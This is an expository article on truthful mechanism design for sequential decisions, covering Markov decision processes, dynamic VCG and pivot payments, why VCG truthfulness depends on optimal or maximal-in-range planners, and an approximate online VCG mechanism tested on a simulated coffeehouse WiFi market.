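# Optimal planning and exact preference reports as costs of mechanism design in sequential decision problems

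## Sequential decisions, private preferences and truthful mechanisms

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it. This is difficult because only the people affected by a decision know their own preferences and costs, and they may have good reason to misreport this private information. A mechanism collects their reports, chooses an outcome based on them, and sets payments. Economists call a mechanism truthful, or non-manipulable, when nobody can gain by making a false report.

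Much of the classic theory concerns a single decision, such as who gets a painting at auction. Many practical problems are chains of decisions, each of which changes the options for the next. The main truthful mechanisms carry over to these chains, but they become harder to run. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey of problems with several agents and several goals, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) attributed this difficulty to two requirements. Somebody has to find an optimal or nearly optimal plan, and the agents have to state their preferences exactly.

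### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a decision problem that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a road authority may have to schedule repair jobs by several contractors. A state is everything about the present that matters for the future, which here means the remaining jobs and the condition of the road. In each state the authority takes an action, such as closing the northern carriageway for contractor B. Transition probabilities then determine how likely each next state is. The crew might finish within the week with probability 0.8, and otherwise be stopped halfway by rain. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the road came to be in that state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state.

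Some problems end after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Others continue indefinitely, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. It is more than a timetable, because it also settles what happens if the rain comes. The value of a policy π from a starting state s₀, for a reward function r, is the total reward it yields on average:

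$$V^{\pi}(s_0; r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value, written V*(s₀; r). Finding one can be hard because there can be very many states. With 20 jobs, the list of those still to do can take 2²⁰ forms, over a million, and each further feature, such as the weather or the condition of the tarmac, multiplies that count.

One MDP can carry several reward functions. Contractor i has its own, r_i, which reflects its private costs, and the authority may have one too, r₀, for the traffic delay that the works cause. Only the authority acts. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, stress that this separates the model from a Markov game, in which every player acts. In *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, by Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), the agents likewise choose only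 what to report about their rewards. If the MDP has a single state, each action is an outcome and the model reduces to ordinary, one-off mechanism design.

### Reports, payments and utility

An agent's private information is called its type. Here the type is the agent's reward function r_i, and the report is the function the agent submits, which may differ from r_i. A mechanism in this setting consists of two rules. The first maps the reports to a policy, and the algorithm that computes this policy is called the planner. The second maps the reports to a payment p_i for each agent.

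The theory nearly always assumes quasi-linear utility, which means value minus payment:

$$U_i = V^{\pi}(s_0; r_i) - p_i$$

This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it measures everything an agent cares about in money and makes one more euro worth the same to a contractor near bankruptcy as to a rich one. But it also separates the choice of policy from the question of who pays. The authority receives whatever the contractors pay, so the payments cancel when everybody's utility is added up, leaving welfare, the sum of the expected values under the policy. Let R be the sum of all the reward functions, including the authority's own if it has one. The welfare of π is then V^π(s₀; R), and a mechanism is efficient if it picks the policy that maximises welfare when everyone reports honestly. The designer can therefore use payments to repair incentives without changing which policy is best.

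Besides being efficient, a mechanism is often required to be individually rational, meaning that an honest agent never ends up worse off than it would by not participating. Neither property by itself ensures that honesty is in an agent's best interest.

### What "truthful" can mean

The strongest version asks for honesty to be a dominant strategy. Write U_i(a, b) for the utility of agent i when it reports a and the others report b, always measured by i's true rewards. Then for every true r_i, every false report r̂_i and every set of reports r̂₋ᵢ by the others,

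$$U_i(r_i, \hat r_{-i}) \;\ge\; U_i(\hat r_i, \hat r_{-i})$$

Under such a mechanism, a contractor's best report is the true one, even if its rivals lie, coordinate their lies or make mistakes. "Best" here means having the highest expected value, so a contractor may still regret a truthful report after an unlucky month of rain, even though the mechanism worked as intended.

A weaker condition is ex post equilibrium, in which honesty is best for each agent, whatever the others' types, provided that the others are honest too. Contractor B has to trust its rivals to tell the truth but need not guess their costs. When agents report again in every period, the condition covers only information available so far, a limit that Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, express with the word "periodic". B's honest report this week would be best even if B could see everyone's current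 costs, but it may not be best given what B discovers next week, such as a collapsed drain under the tarmac. Honesty generally cannot be made a dominant strategy here, because rivals see past reports and, if they were free to lie, could make their later reports depend on them.

Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the weakest of these. Honesty is an agent's best strategy on average, provided the other agents are honest and the agent has correct beliefs about how likely their types are. The guarantee fails if those beliefs are wrong. *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design* (Parkes and Singh, 2003) achieves this kind of truthfulness with a mechanism that implements the optimal policy of an MDP. The agents arrive and leave over time, and can lie about when they do so as well as about their values.

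Each version has an approximate form. Subtracting ε from the right-hand side of the inequality gives ε-truthfulness, which means that no agent can gain more than ε from a false report. Rădulescu and colleagues define an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in the same way, reasoning that an agent will not bother to change its behaviour for so small a gain. ε is an amount of money, so whether it is small depends on what is at stake. It limits only the gain from a false report, so if ε is 50 euros, a contractor may still be able to gain 50 euros by exaggerating wildly.

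Approximate mechanisms entered the subject because planners cannot always find an optimal policy. In *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*, Parkes, Yanovsky and Singh (2004) observed that the MDP behind such a mechanism is in practice too large to solve, and that agents may be able to exploit the resulting approximation. In *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025), the seller does not know the MDP's transition probabilities and must learn them along the way, so the resulting mechanism is only approximately truthful.

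### The VCG mechanism

The best-known truthful mechanism bears the names of William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it in papers published between 1961 and 1973. For a single decision the VCG mechanism works as follows. Choose the outcome x* with the highest total of reported values v̂. Then charge each agent the loss that its presence causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_{x} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^{*})$$

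Suppose the authority can grant only one road closure and three contractors want it. Each would earn a public fee for its job, minus costs that only the contractor knows, leaving profits of 100, 60 and 20 thousand euros for A, B and C. A gets the closure. Without A, the others could have earned 60 thousand euros, and with A they earn nothing, so A pays 60 thousand. B and C pay nothing because their presence does not change what anyone else gets. This is a second-price auction. A's report affects A's payment only through the outcome it leads to, which is why the mechanism is truthful.

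VCG is one of the Groves mechanisms, which share the second term of the formula and differ in the first. For static problems, only Groves mechanisms are both efficient and truthful in dominant strategies. *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, an elementary introduction to the field, extends this result to dynamic problems.

### VCG with policies instead of outcomes

To move from one decision to many, replace the outcomes with policies. Lyu and colleagues give the definition for agents whose rewards may vary with the state and from one step to the next, according to reward functions that are fixed as part of the MDP. Write R₋ᵢ for the sum of all reported reward functions except that of agent i. The authority computes the policy π that maximises reported welfare, and agent i pays

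$$p_i = V^{*}(s_0; R_{-i}) - V^{\pi}(s_0; R_{-i})$$

The first term is the best value the others could get if i's preferences were ignored, and the second is the value they get under the chosen policy. When the horizon is one step, the formula is the same as the static one.

Now let the authority grant one closure per week until all three jobs are done, and let each week of delay cost a contractor a tenth of its profit, so that γ = 0.9. Leave out the rain, and let the authority have no stake of its own. The best policy takes the jobs in order of profit, and its welfare is 100 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.81 × 20 = 170.2. The charges follow from the formula, in thousands of euros:

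| Contractor | Week | Others' best value without it | Others' value under the policy | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 78.0 | 70.2 | 7.8 | 92.2 |
| B | 2 | 118.0 | 116.2 | 1.8 | 52.2 |
| C | 3 | 154.0 | 154.0 | 0 | 16.2 |

A's charge has dropped from 60 to 7.8 because A now delays the others by a week instead of shutting them out. Bergemann and Välimäki derive the same effect in general for tasks that compete for a central facility, where an agent pays the cost of the delay it imposes on less valuable tasks.

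If B reports 110 to jump the queue, the authority puts B first and A second. B's job is then worth 60 to it instead of 54, but the others' value falls from 116.2 to 106.2 and B's charge rises to 11.8. B ends up with 48.2, which is 4 less than if it had reported truthfully, and the wrong order reduces total welfare by exactly the same amount.

Lyu and colleagues show that the dynamic VCG mechanism is efficient, individually rational and truthful in dominant strategies when the transition probabilities are known and the reported rewards are available. They assume that the agents' rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sign of the rewards affects how the charge is calculated. If the authority hires the contractors and each job is purely a cost to the firm that does it, the benchmark without contractor i must exclude every plan that uses i's labour. The charge is then negative, so the authority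 pays the contractor.

The rule also requires the authority to solve the MDP once with everybody's reports and once more for each contractor, with that contractor left out. With thirty contractors, it must solve thirty-one planning problems.

### Types that change, and budgets that balance

Contractors learn about their own costs while they work, so a single report at the start cannot include what they find out later. In the dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki, each agent reports its current type in every period, and the authority takes the action that is efficient given those reports. Each agent then pays for its effect on the others in that period, which is their immediate loss from its presence plus the discounted change in what they can achieve from the next period on. In the road example, A pays 7.8 in the first week and B pays 2 in the second, which is 1.8 when discounted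 to the start, so the totals match the table. With payments timed this way, each agent receives its marginal contribution to welfare in every possible continuation, which makes truthful reporting incentive compatible in the periodic ex post sense. The result requires each contractor's private information to be independent of the others'.

Under this mechanism the authority collects a surplus. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) showed how to keep the money among the agents. It begins with payments that make honesty an ex post equilibrium but do not add up to zero. For independent types, it then bases incentive payments on expectations. Each agent receives the change that its report makes to the others' expected value, and the others fund that sum. These payments add up to zero, but honesty is now only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee. There may also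 be other equilibria besides the honest one. According to *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, both of these mechanisms might admit only inefficient equilibria once one discards weakly dominated strategies, those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

### The two conditions in the 2019 survey

Rădulescu and colleagues study problems in which a policy has several kinds of consequence. For example, a programme of road works produces both costs and traffic delay. Each policy therefore has a value vector, with one expected return for each objective. An agent's preferences are represented by a utility function that maps this vector to one number. If the function is linear, with a fixed weight on each objective, the weighted objectives add up to an ordinary reward function and the dynamic VCG rule applies unchanged. Other utility functions may not reduce to rewards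 that add up step by step.

The survey classifies such problems by whether all agents receive the same vector or each receives its own, and by whose utility the policy should serve. The claim about mechanism design concerns the case in which the agents share one vector but value it differently, and a designer wants to maximise a social welfare function over their individual utilities. That function may also depend on the vector itself, for instance on pollution levels in traffic. The designer sets payments so that no agent has an incentive to lie about its preferences. If this succeeds, the problem becomes fully cooperative from the planner's point of view, and methods for a single team apply. The survey's example is a public tender for road maintenance.

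The drawback, according to Rădulescu and colleagues, is that mechanism design methods "typically require (near-)optimal policies" and that agents must state their preferences exactly; otherwise the mechanism may be open to manipulation. The need for near-optimal policies restricts the choice of planning method, which matters most in highly complex sequential problems. The need for exact preferences restricts how a planner can obtain the utility functions. A company bidding in a tender can be expected to know its own costs and margins, but someone who has to weigh several objectives may find it very hard, or even impossible, to write down their utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues doubt that truthful reporting is feasible at all for such a person.

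They do not derive the two conditions or say which version of truthfulness they mean. "Typically" qualifies only the first condition, so the sentence allows for a mechanism that stays truthful with a crude planner, but a single truthful mechanism that works with inexact reports would contradict the second condition. The bracketed "near" is the loosest part of the claim, because they give no figure for how far a policy may fall short of the optimum, or for how much an agent could then gain by lying.

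## Why VCG payments need an optimal policy

VCG payments need a (near-)optimal policy because the proof that they make honesty the best strategy depends on it. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham include that proof in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* "only to stress how easy it is". Only one step assumes that the chosen policy is optimal, and that step fails with a weaker planner.

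### The proof

Take an agent i with true reward function r_i, and hold everybody else's reports fixed, honest or not. As before, R₋ᵢ is the sum of all reported reward functions except that of agent i. Suppose that agent i's report leads the planner to a policy π. The agent gets V^π(s₀; r_i) from the policy and pays the VCG charge, so its utility is

$$U_i = V^{\pi}(s_0; r_i) + V^{\pi}(s_0; R_{-i}) - V^{*}(s_0; R_{-i}) = V^{\pi}(s_0;\, r_i + R_{-i}) - V^{*}(s_0; R_{-i})$$

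The first two values can be added because both are expected totals under the same policy, π. Their sum is the welfare of π, with agent i's rewards counted at their true value and everyone else's as reported. The last term is the best the others could do without agent i, and agent i's report cannot change it. Agent i's utility is therefore highest under the policy that maximizes this welfare.

The planner receives a report r̂_i and picks the policy that maximises V^π(s₀; r̂_i + R₋ᵢ). If the report is true, this is the quantity agent i wants to maximise. A false report makes the planner maximise something else, which may lead to the same policy but cannot lead to one that is better for the agent, so honesty is a dominant strategy. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) makes this argument for policies in an MDP.

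Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, call a mechanism "VCG-based" if it keeps the VCG payment formula but may compute the outcome with any algorithm. They show that an agent's utility still equals welfare plus a term outside its control, so the agent still wants the policy with the highest welfare. With a poor planner, however, an honest report may not lead to that policy, and the agent may need to make a false report to get it.

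### A greedy planner and the gain from lying

Suppose the road authority has two weeks left before winter, with one closure slot in each, and ignore discounting. Contractor A would earn 10 thousand euros from its job and can use either slot. Contractor B would earn 8 thousand and can use only the first. The authority knows when each contractor is free, but not how much each would earn. The best policy gives B the first slot and A the second, for a total welfare of 18 thousand euros.

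A greedy planner takes the slots in order and gives each one to the highest report among the contractors who can use it. It puts A in the first slot, has nobody left for the second, and reaches a welfare of 10. B would have earned 8 without A and earns nothing with A, so A pays 8 and nets 2. If A reports 7 instead, B goes first and A second. B now earns the same with or without A, so A pays nothing and nets 10. By lying, A gains 8 thousand euros, the same amount by which the greedy plan fell short of the best one.

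The two numbers agree because of a general bound. Write f(r̂_i) for the policy that the planner returns when agent i reports r̂_i, and W_i(π) for V^π(s₀; r_i + R₋ᵢ), the welfare of π at agent i's true rewards. The term that agent i cannot influence drops out when one compares a lie with the truth:

$$U_i(\hat r_i) - U_i(r_i) = W_i\big(f(\hat r_i)\big) - W_i\big(f(r_i)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} W_i(\pi) - W_i\big(f(r_i)\big)$$

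The gain from lying is at most the optimal welfare minus the welfare the planner reaches when the agent is truthful. An agent gains this full amount if a false report leads the planner to the optimum, as A's report of 7 does. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, apply the same reasoning to auctions of many identical units and derive a guarantee for planners whose error has a known limit. Since the other agents may lie too, limiting the gain in every situation requires limiting the planner's error for every combination of reports, including those that honest agents would never submit.

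The bound also depends on applying the payment formula to everyone. Nisan and Ronen give the example of a faulty auction that sells a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Suppose Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million, and the planner's error is $0.3 million. If Alice instead bids just below Bob, she wins, pays $1 million and makes a profit of $1 million. The full formula would have paid her $0.7 million for bidding honestly and losing, because the item is worth $1.7 million to Bob and, without her, the same rule would have given it to Carol, who values it at $1 million. Her gain from lying would then be $0.3 million, equal to the error. But most auctioneers would pay losers nothing, in which case she gains $1 million by lying. The bound no longer applies because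 her payment doesn't depend on welfare in the same way when she wins and when she loses.

### Why lies do not reliably repair the plan

An agent in a VCG-based mechanism can gain from a lie only if the lie raises welfare, measured by the agent's own true rewards and the others' reports. Such a lie can correct a planner's mistake. In the two-slot problem, A's lie raises welfare from 10 to 18, and B gets a job it would otherwise have lost. This example does not show that manipulation is harmless in general.

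Now a third contractor, C, joins, who would earn 9 thousand euros and can use only the second slot. The greedy planner happens to find the best policy, with A first and C second. If A reports 7, B gets the first slot, C gets the second, and A gets no slot.

| Contractors | A's report | First slot | Second slot | Welfare | A's charge | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | A | empty | 10 | 8 | 2 |
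| A, B | 7 | B | A | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| A, B, C | 10 | A | C | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 7 | B | C | 17 | 0 | 0 |

When C bids, the lie that gained A 8 instead loses A 2, and total welfare also falls by 2. A has to choose its report before it knows whether C will bid. If A thinks C will bid with probability q, the lie raises A's expected gain when 8(1 − q) exceeds 2q, which holds for any q below 0.8. So if A thinks C has an even chance of bidding, it will report 7. If C does bid, the authority then gets a worse plan than its crude planner would have found from honest reports.

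B also has a reason to misreport. Without C, it could report 11, take the first slot for free and gain 8. With C bidding, the same report would put B first and A second, and B would pay 9 for a job worth 8. Neither A nor B has a report that is always best, so each has to guess who else is bidding and how.

The guessing gets worse when agents respond to each other's lies. In the faulty auction, once Alice has bid below Bob, Bob wants to bid even lower, and Carol may end up with the item although she values it least. Nisan and Ronen conclude that no bidder has a dominant strategy and that the outcome depends on the bidders' beliefs, attitudes to risk and sophistication. Each agent's payoff also tracks welfare as calculated from the others' reports, so if they have lied, an agent that raises its payoff may lower true welfare. The planner's error on honest reports therefore limits what one agent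 can gain by lying, but not how much welfare may be lost when several agents lie.

### The policy must be optimal, the benchmark need not be

The proof requires an exact solution to only one of the planning problems that a VCG mechanism has to solve, the one that produces the policy. The mechanism solves the others to compute V*(s₀; R₋ᵢ), the benchmark for agent i's charge.

If agents report repeatedly, the policy has to be optimal after every history of reports. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2012), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, consider agents who each have their own MDP and a current state that only they can see. In one of their examples, a taxi dispatcher relies on drivers to report their positions. In every period, the dispatcher carries out the action that the optimal policy prescribes for the reported positions and gives each driver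 a transfer equal to the other drivers' total reward in that period. Cavallo and colleagues show that honesty is then best for a driver at any point, whatever anyone did before, as long as the others are honest from then on. They consider a driver who lies once and is honest afterwards. From that moment on, the driver's own rewards and transfers add up to the total reward of all drivers. The policy already maximises this total from the true state, so the lie cannot help.

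That argument needs a policy that is optimal from every state, including states reached only through false reports. Suppose a false report last night sent a cab to the wrong end of town. If the dispatcher's plan from there is a bad one, the driver can gain by lying again to get a better plan. A driver who had always been honest would have no reason to start lying even if the policy were optimal only along the path that honest reports produce, because no other path yields a higher total. The proof also needs the drivers to discount the future at the same rate, and the dispatcher to have the correct model of every driver's MDP. With a wrong model, even a perfect algorithm may compute a policy that is not optimal for the real problem.

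The benchmark can be any number that the agent's report does not affect. Kothari and colleagues point out that limiting the gain from lying does not require their approximation results for the problems without agent i, because the benchmark cancels when the agent compares two reports. The taxi mechanism in its basic form sets the benchmark to zero and charges no one. This makes it truthful but very expensive, because its transfers to n agents total (n − 1) times the optimal welfare. In the two-slot problem with A and B, an authority that found the best policy would pay 8 to A and 10 to B.

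To avoid this deficit, Cavallo and colleagues subtract a fixed charge from each agent i's transfer in every period. They base the charge on the rewards the other agents can expect under the joint policy with agent i present, starting from an initial state that the planner knows. No report can change this charge, so honesty remains optimal even though the charge differs from the usual VCG benchmark. Each agent's charges and transfers cancel on average, but not necessarily in a particular run. In one of their examples, an agent earns 0.4 per period and pays a charge of 0.5, expecting the other agent's rewards to bring it a transfer of 0.5. If the other agent happens to earn nothing from then on, the first agent loses 0.1 in every period and would rather leave.

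If the charge were recalculated from the state that the system has actually reached, agent i could reduce it by lying, because its own reports may have helped to bring that state about. For example, it could steer another agent into a position with no prospects. The dynamic pivot mechanism recalculates its benchmark in every period but avoids this problem. Each period's charge subtracts the expected value of the benchmark that the next period's charge adds back, so when the charges are summed, only the initial benchmark is left on average.

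Errors in the benchmark affect who is willing to take part and how much money the authority collects. An overestimate raises the agent's charge by the size of the error, and an underestimate lowers it. If the policy is optimal and the benchmark is exact, an honest agent whose rewards are never negative cannot lose by taking part, because the authority could always carry out the plan it would have chosen without that agent. This reasoning fails if the policy is suboptimal.

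Suppose D replaces C as the third contractor. D can use only the second slot and would earn 1 thousand euros from it. The greedy planner puts A first and D second, for a welfare of 11. Without D, the best plan would have been B and then A, worth 18. Under the chosen policy, A and B together get 10, so D pays the difference of 8 for a job worth 1. D told the truth and still lost 7 thousand euros because of the planner's mistake. Lyu and colleagues calculate payments for an arbitrary policy in the same way, using the exact optimum without the agent as the baseline.

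If the authority also uses the greedy planner for the benchmark, it finds a value of 10 without D and charges D nothing. D is now willing to take part, but the authority's revenue from the three contractors drops from 16 to 8. This remedy always works in the two-slot problem because the greedy planner never does worse when it has one more contractor to choose from. Other planners can do worse with an extra contractor, and an honest agent may then still lose. Nisan and Ronen propose running the planner once on all the reports and once more for each agent, with that agent's values replaced by the lowest possible ones, and carrying out the best plan found, so that welfare never falls below the benchmark. Kothari and colleagues suggest a similar correction to the estimated welfare, but neither correction makes a mechanism with an approximate planner truthful.

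### Planners that leave nothing to gain

The bound is only an upper limit, and lying may gain nothing even when the plan is poor. If an authority ignores the reports and always carries out the same timetable, its plan may be terrible, but nobody can gain by lying because no report changes anything. Another authority might decide in advance to consider only two timetables, B then A or A then C, and choose whichever has the higher reported welfare. If A's job is worth only 1 thousand euros, the planner reaches a welfare of 10, while B and C together could have earned 17. With VCG payments, the contractors still have no reason to lie, because the planner already chooses the better of the two timetables by reported welfare and no report can add a third.

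A planner is maximal-in-range if, for every combination of reports, it returns a policy with the highest reported welfare in some set fixed before the reports arrive, called its range. The earlier proof applies word for word, with "the best policy" replaced by "the best policy in the range", so VCG payments make any such planner truthful. The greedy planner is not maximal-in-range. Its range must include the plan with B first and A second, since A can obtain that plan by reporting 7, but when A truthfully reports 10, the planner returns a plan with lower reported welfare.

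In a combinatorial auction, several items are for sale at once and agents bid on bundles of them. Nisan and Ronen proved that if a VCG-based mechanism for such an auction is truthful, some maximal-in-range algorithm achieves the same welfare as the mechanism's own algorithm for every combination of values. The two algorithms can differ only in how they break ties.

If a single agent could obtain a better outcome by changing its report, it would do so, and the mechanism would not be truthful. In a truthful mechanism, the chosen outcome is therefore at least as good as any that one agent could obtain by changing its report. But some outcomes in the range may require several agents to change their reports together. Nisan and Ronen extend the argument to these outcomes by changing the reports one agent at a time.

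Suppose a mechanism is truthful, but for some values v its algorithm does not return y, the best allocation in its range. Since y is in the range, the algorithm returns it for some other values, w. Let z be a third set of values, in which each agent has the same values as in v, except that it places an enormous value on any bundle that contains its share of y.

The algorithm returns y at w. If the first agent's values change to those in z and the algorithm returns a different allocation, that allocation must have higher welfare than y, or the agent would go back to its old report. Given the enormous value, it must also include everything the agent gets in y. But then an agent with the old values would have preferred it too, and would have gained by submitting the new report. This contradicts truthfulness, so the algorithm must still return y. The same reasoning applies to each agent in turn,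 until all of them have the values in z.

Next, the agents switch to their values in v, again one at a time. At every stage y remains the best allocation in the range, because the values in z differ from those in v only in favouring y. If the algorithm stopped returning y when an agent switched to v, that agent would gain by reporting its values in z instead. The algorithm therefore still returns y when all the agents have their values in v, which contradicts the assumption that it does not. This argument excludes values at which two allocations have equal welfare, but Nisan and Ronen extend the result to those values by continuity.

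They see the theorem as bad news. They call a mechanism reasonable if, whenever only one agent has any use for an item, that agent gets it. A truthful VCG-based mechanism that is not optimal cannot be reasonable. Its range must lack some allocation, since otherwise it would always find the optimum. If each agent wants only its share in that missing allocation, their wishes do not conflict, yet the mechanism cannot satisfy them all, so some agent fails to get an item that nobody else wants.

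Finding the best allocation in a combinatorial auction is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, so no truthful VCG-based mechanism that runs in polynomial time is reasonable. Nisan and Ronen expect most natural algorithms, such as greedy allocation and local search, to be reasonable in this sense. If they are, VCG payments cannot make them truthful. An unreasonable mechanism can still be useful, because it may waste an item in a few contrived cases and do well otherwise. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, use the theorem to build truthful mechanisms with carefully chosen ranges.

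### From auctions to policies

Nisan and Ronen's second theorem covers problems in which a mechanism must allocate tasks at the lowest total cost and agents' costs have no upper limit. For these problems, a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either optimal or, for some costs, arbitrarily far from optimal. One example is finding the cheapest route through a network in which each link belongs to an agent who alone knows its cost. Such a route is a policy for a deterministic MDP, so the theorem already covers a simple kind of sequential problem.

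To see why, suppose that for some set of costs the mechanism picks a route that is not the cheapest. Now raise the cost of every link outside the cheapest route to an enormous amount, one owner at a time. The mechanism cannot switch to the cheapest route, because then an owner with the original, lower cost would have gained by exaggerating it. It therefore keeps choosing some other route, and every other route now includes at least one link with an enormous cost, while the cheapest route costs the same as before. An authority that hires contractors by this method would have to find the cheapest plan every time or accept that, for some costs, it will overspend without limit.

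When chance is involved, the more general version of the first theorem in Dobzinski and Nisan's *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2006) is more useful. It applies to any set of outcomes, provided that two conditions hold. First, a tiny change in the agents' values can always break a tie in welfare. Second, for any outcome and any two sets of values that an agent might have, there is a third set such that moving from either of the two to the third raises the value of this outcome at least as much as the value of any other.

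An MDP with finitely many states and actions meets both conditions if an agent can have any reward function. Ties between policies are exceptional if we count two policies as the same when they differ only in states that they never reach. To favour a particular policy, we can take either of the agent's two reward functions and add a large bonus each time the authority takes the action that this policy prescribes. Any other policy misses some of the bonus, and a large enough bonus outweighs any difference between the two reward functions. The characterisation therefore holds for deterministic policies, so VCG payments are truthful only if, for every combination of reports, the planner does as well as one that finds the exact optimum within a fixed set of policies.

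A similar problem arises in an MDP, although the test of reasonableness does not apply directly because there are no items to hand out. If a truthful VCG-based planner is not optimal, some policy is missing from its range. If every agent then receives a large enough bonus for each action that this policy prescribes, the policy becomes the best one for every agent, by an arbitrarily large margin, but the planner still returns a worse one.

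These results apply only to VCG payments, a single report at the start, and planners that do not randomise. Nisan and Ronen extend their theorems to payments that weight the agents unequally, but not to quite different payments, which can make some greedy planners truthful when preferences are simple enough. They leave open whether their theorem holds for randomised algorithms, for the weaker Bayes-Nash form of truthfulness, or for agents whose values have an upper limit. The last case matters for MDPs because Lyu and colleagues, for instance, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an agent already reports a reward of 1 for an action, no bonus can be added, and the argument that extends the theorem from auctions to policies may fail. A suboptimal planner might then be truthful with VCG payments without being maximal-in-range, though the theorem does not show what such a planner would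 look like.

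## What near-optimal planning guarantees

Under VCG payments, an agent can gain no more from lying than the amount by which welfare falls short of the optimum when that agent is honest. If the planner keeps this shortfall below ε for every combination of reports, the mechanism is ε-truthful. This guarantee requires a proof that the planner stays within ε, which Parkes and colleagues gave for a planner that never solves the whole MDP.

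### Charging agents who come and go

Their mechanism, online VCG, serves agents who arrive and leave over time, such as customers who want WiFi in a coffeehouse. On arrival, each customer reports how long they will stay and how much they value each period online. The state h records all the reports and all the channels granted so far. New customers are random draws from a distribution that everybody knows, so the café can calculate the expected welfare from any state onwards. Customer i pays

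$$p_i = \hat v_i - \big[V^{\pi}(h) - V^{\pi}(h \setminus i)\big]$$

Here v̂_i is the reported value of the service that i eventually gets, h is the state when i arrives, and h∖i is the same state without i. Suppose expected welfare at the café is 40 with the customer and 37 without. If the customer gets service worth 6, they pay 3. If people with higher values arrive and the customer gets nothing, the café pays them 3. An honest customer nets 3 either way, which is their expected contribution to welfare.

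Parkes and Singh had already shown that honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of this mechanism if the policy is optimal, the model is correct and the MDP satisfies a condition called stalling. The model matters because the payment depends on predicted welfare. If the café overestimates how much long-staying customers add to welfare, a customer may gain by claiming a long stay. Stalling means that when an agent arrives, the planner does at least as well as it would by ignoring the agent for one period. This holds whenever an arrival does not force the planner to change its action. Without stalling, an agent could gain by reporting a later arrival.

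### Planning from a sampled tree

The café's MDP has far too many states to solve exactly, so Parkes and colleagues replaced the exact planner with sparse sampling. This algorithm, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, chooses an action only for the current state. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and reward.

The algorithm simulates every available action m times from the current state. It does the same from each resulting state, building a tree that extends to the end of the horizon. It then calculates values backwards from the end of the tree, where states have a value of zero. An action's value is the average, over its m samples, of the reward plus the value of the next state, and a state's value is the value of its best action. The café takes the action with the highest estimated value at the root, observes the actual next state, and builds a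 new tree from there.

The tree also estimates V(h), and a second tree that starts without the new customer estimates V(h∖i). The café can therefore set a price without knowing the value of any state it never visits.

With n actions and a horizon of T periods, the running time is O((nC)^T), where C is a polynomial in n, T, 1/ε and the largest expected reward. This bound does not depend on the number of states, so a problem with 10³⁰ states takes no longer than one with a thousand. But the time grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and six samples of each, every state in the tree has 24 successors, so the lowest level has about 330,000 states when looking four periods ahead and about 10⁶⁹ when looking fifty ahead.

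The planner's policy then has a value within ε of the optimum from every state, including states the system reaches only after a false report.

### From ε to 4ε

Parkes and colleagues first analyse a version in which the café collects payments only at the end. The café reruns the same planner without customer i and charges i the difference between what the others would have got without i and what they actually got. These are VCG payments with a planner that falls at most ε short of optimal, so a customer gains at most ε on average by lying, and honest reporting is an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

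In the online version, the café calculates each payment from the estimated values V(h) and V(h∖i) instead of from the completed run. Each estimate can be off by ε on average, so their combined error can be 2ε. The delayed payment depends on what the approximate policy actually achieves, which may be another ε below the optimum. Expected payments in the two versions therefore differ by at most 3ε. Parkes and colleagues add this to the first ε to conclude that honesty is a 4ε-equilibrium.

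The last addition should count the 3ε error twice, because it could make an honest report more expensive and a false one cheaper. The separate limits then add up to 7ε. Comparing the two reports directly gives a lower limit if the customer cannot lie about when they arrive. The value without the customer is then the same for both reports and cancels. The estimate for an honest report is at most ε below the optimum, and the estimate for a false one is at most 2ε above what the policy delivers, so the customer gains at most 3ε by lying. Each limit is a small multiple of ε, which the café can lower if it can take more samples.

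### The coffeehouse experiment

Parkes and colleagues simulated a coffeehouse with five WiFi channels over 50 periods. In the default setting, up to five customers arrived per period, valued each period online at 1, 2 or 3, and stayed for 1, 2 or 6 periods. The planner looked four periods ahead and drew six samples per action. They compared this with a simpler café that sold a fixed number of periods at a fixed price and offered them to waiting customers in random order. They chose both the number of periods and the price in advance to maximise expected total value.

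The planner produced more value than the fixed price, both when the number of customers varied from 2 to 12 and when the number of channels varied from 3 to 10. Its advantage was largest at medium demand. With few customers there is little to decide, and with very many even a crude rule fills the channels with people who value them. The planner usually raised more revenue as well.

To compare the planner with an exact solution, Parkes and colleagues had to shrink the problem to two channels, at most two arrivals per period and stays of up to three periods. Over 100 simulated instances, sparse sampling reached up to 96% of the optimal value in less than 1% of the exact method's time. Ignoring customers who could not win a channel against the others present made sparse sampling even faster and slightly more accurate.

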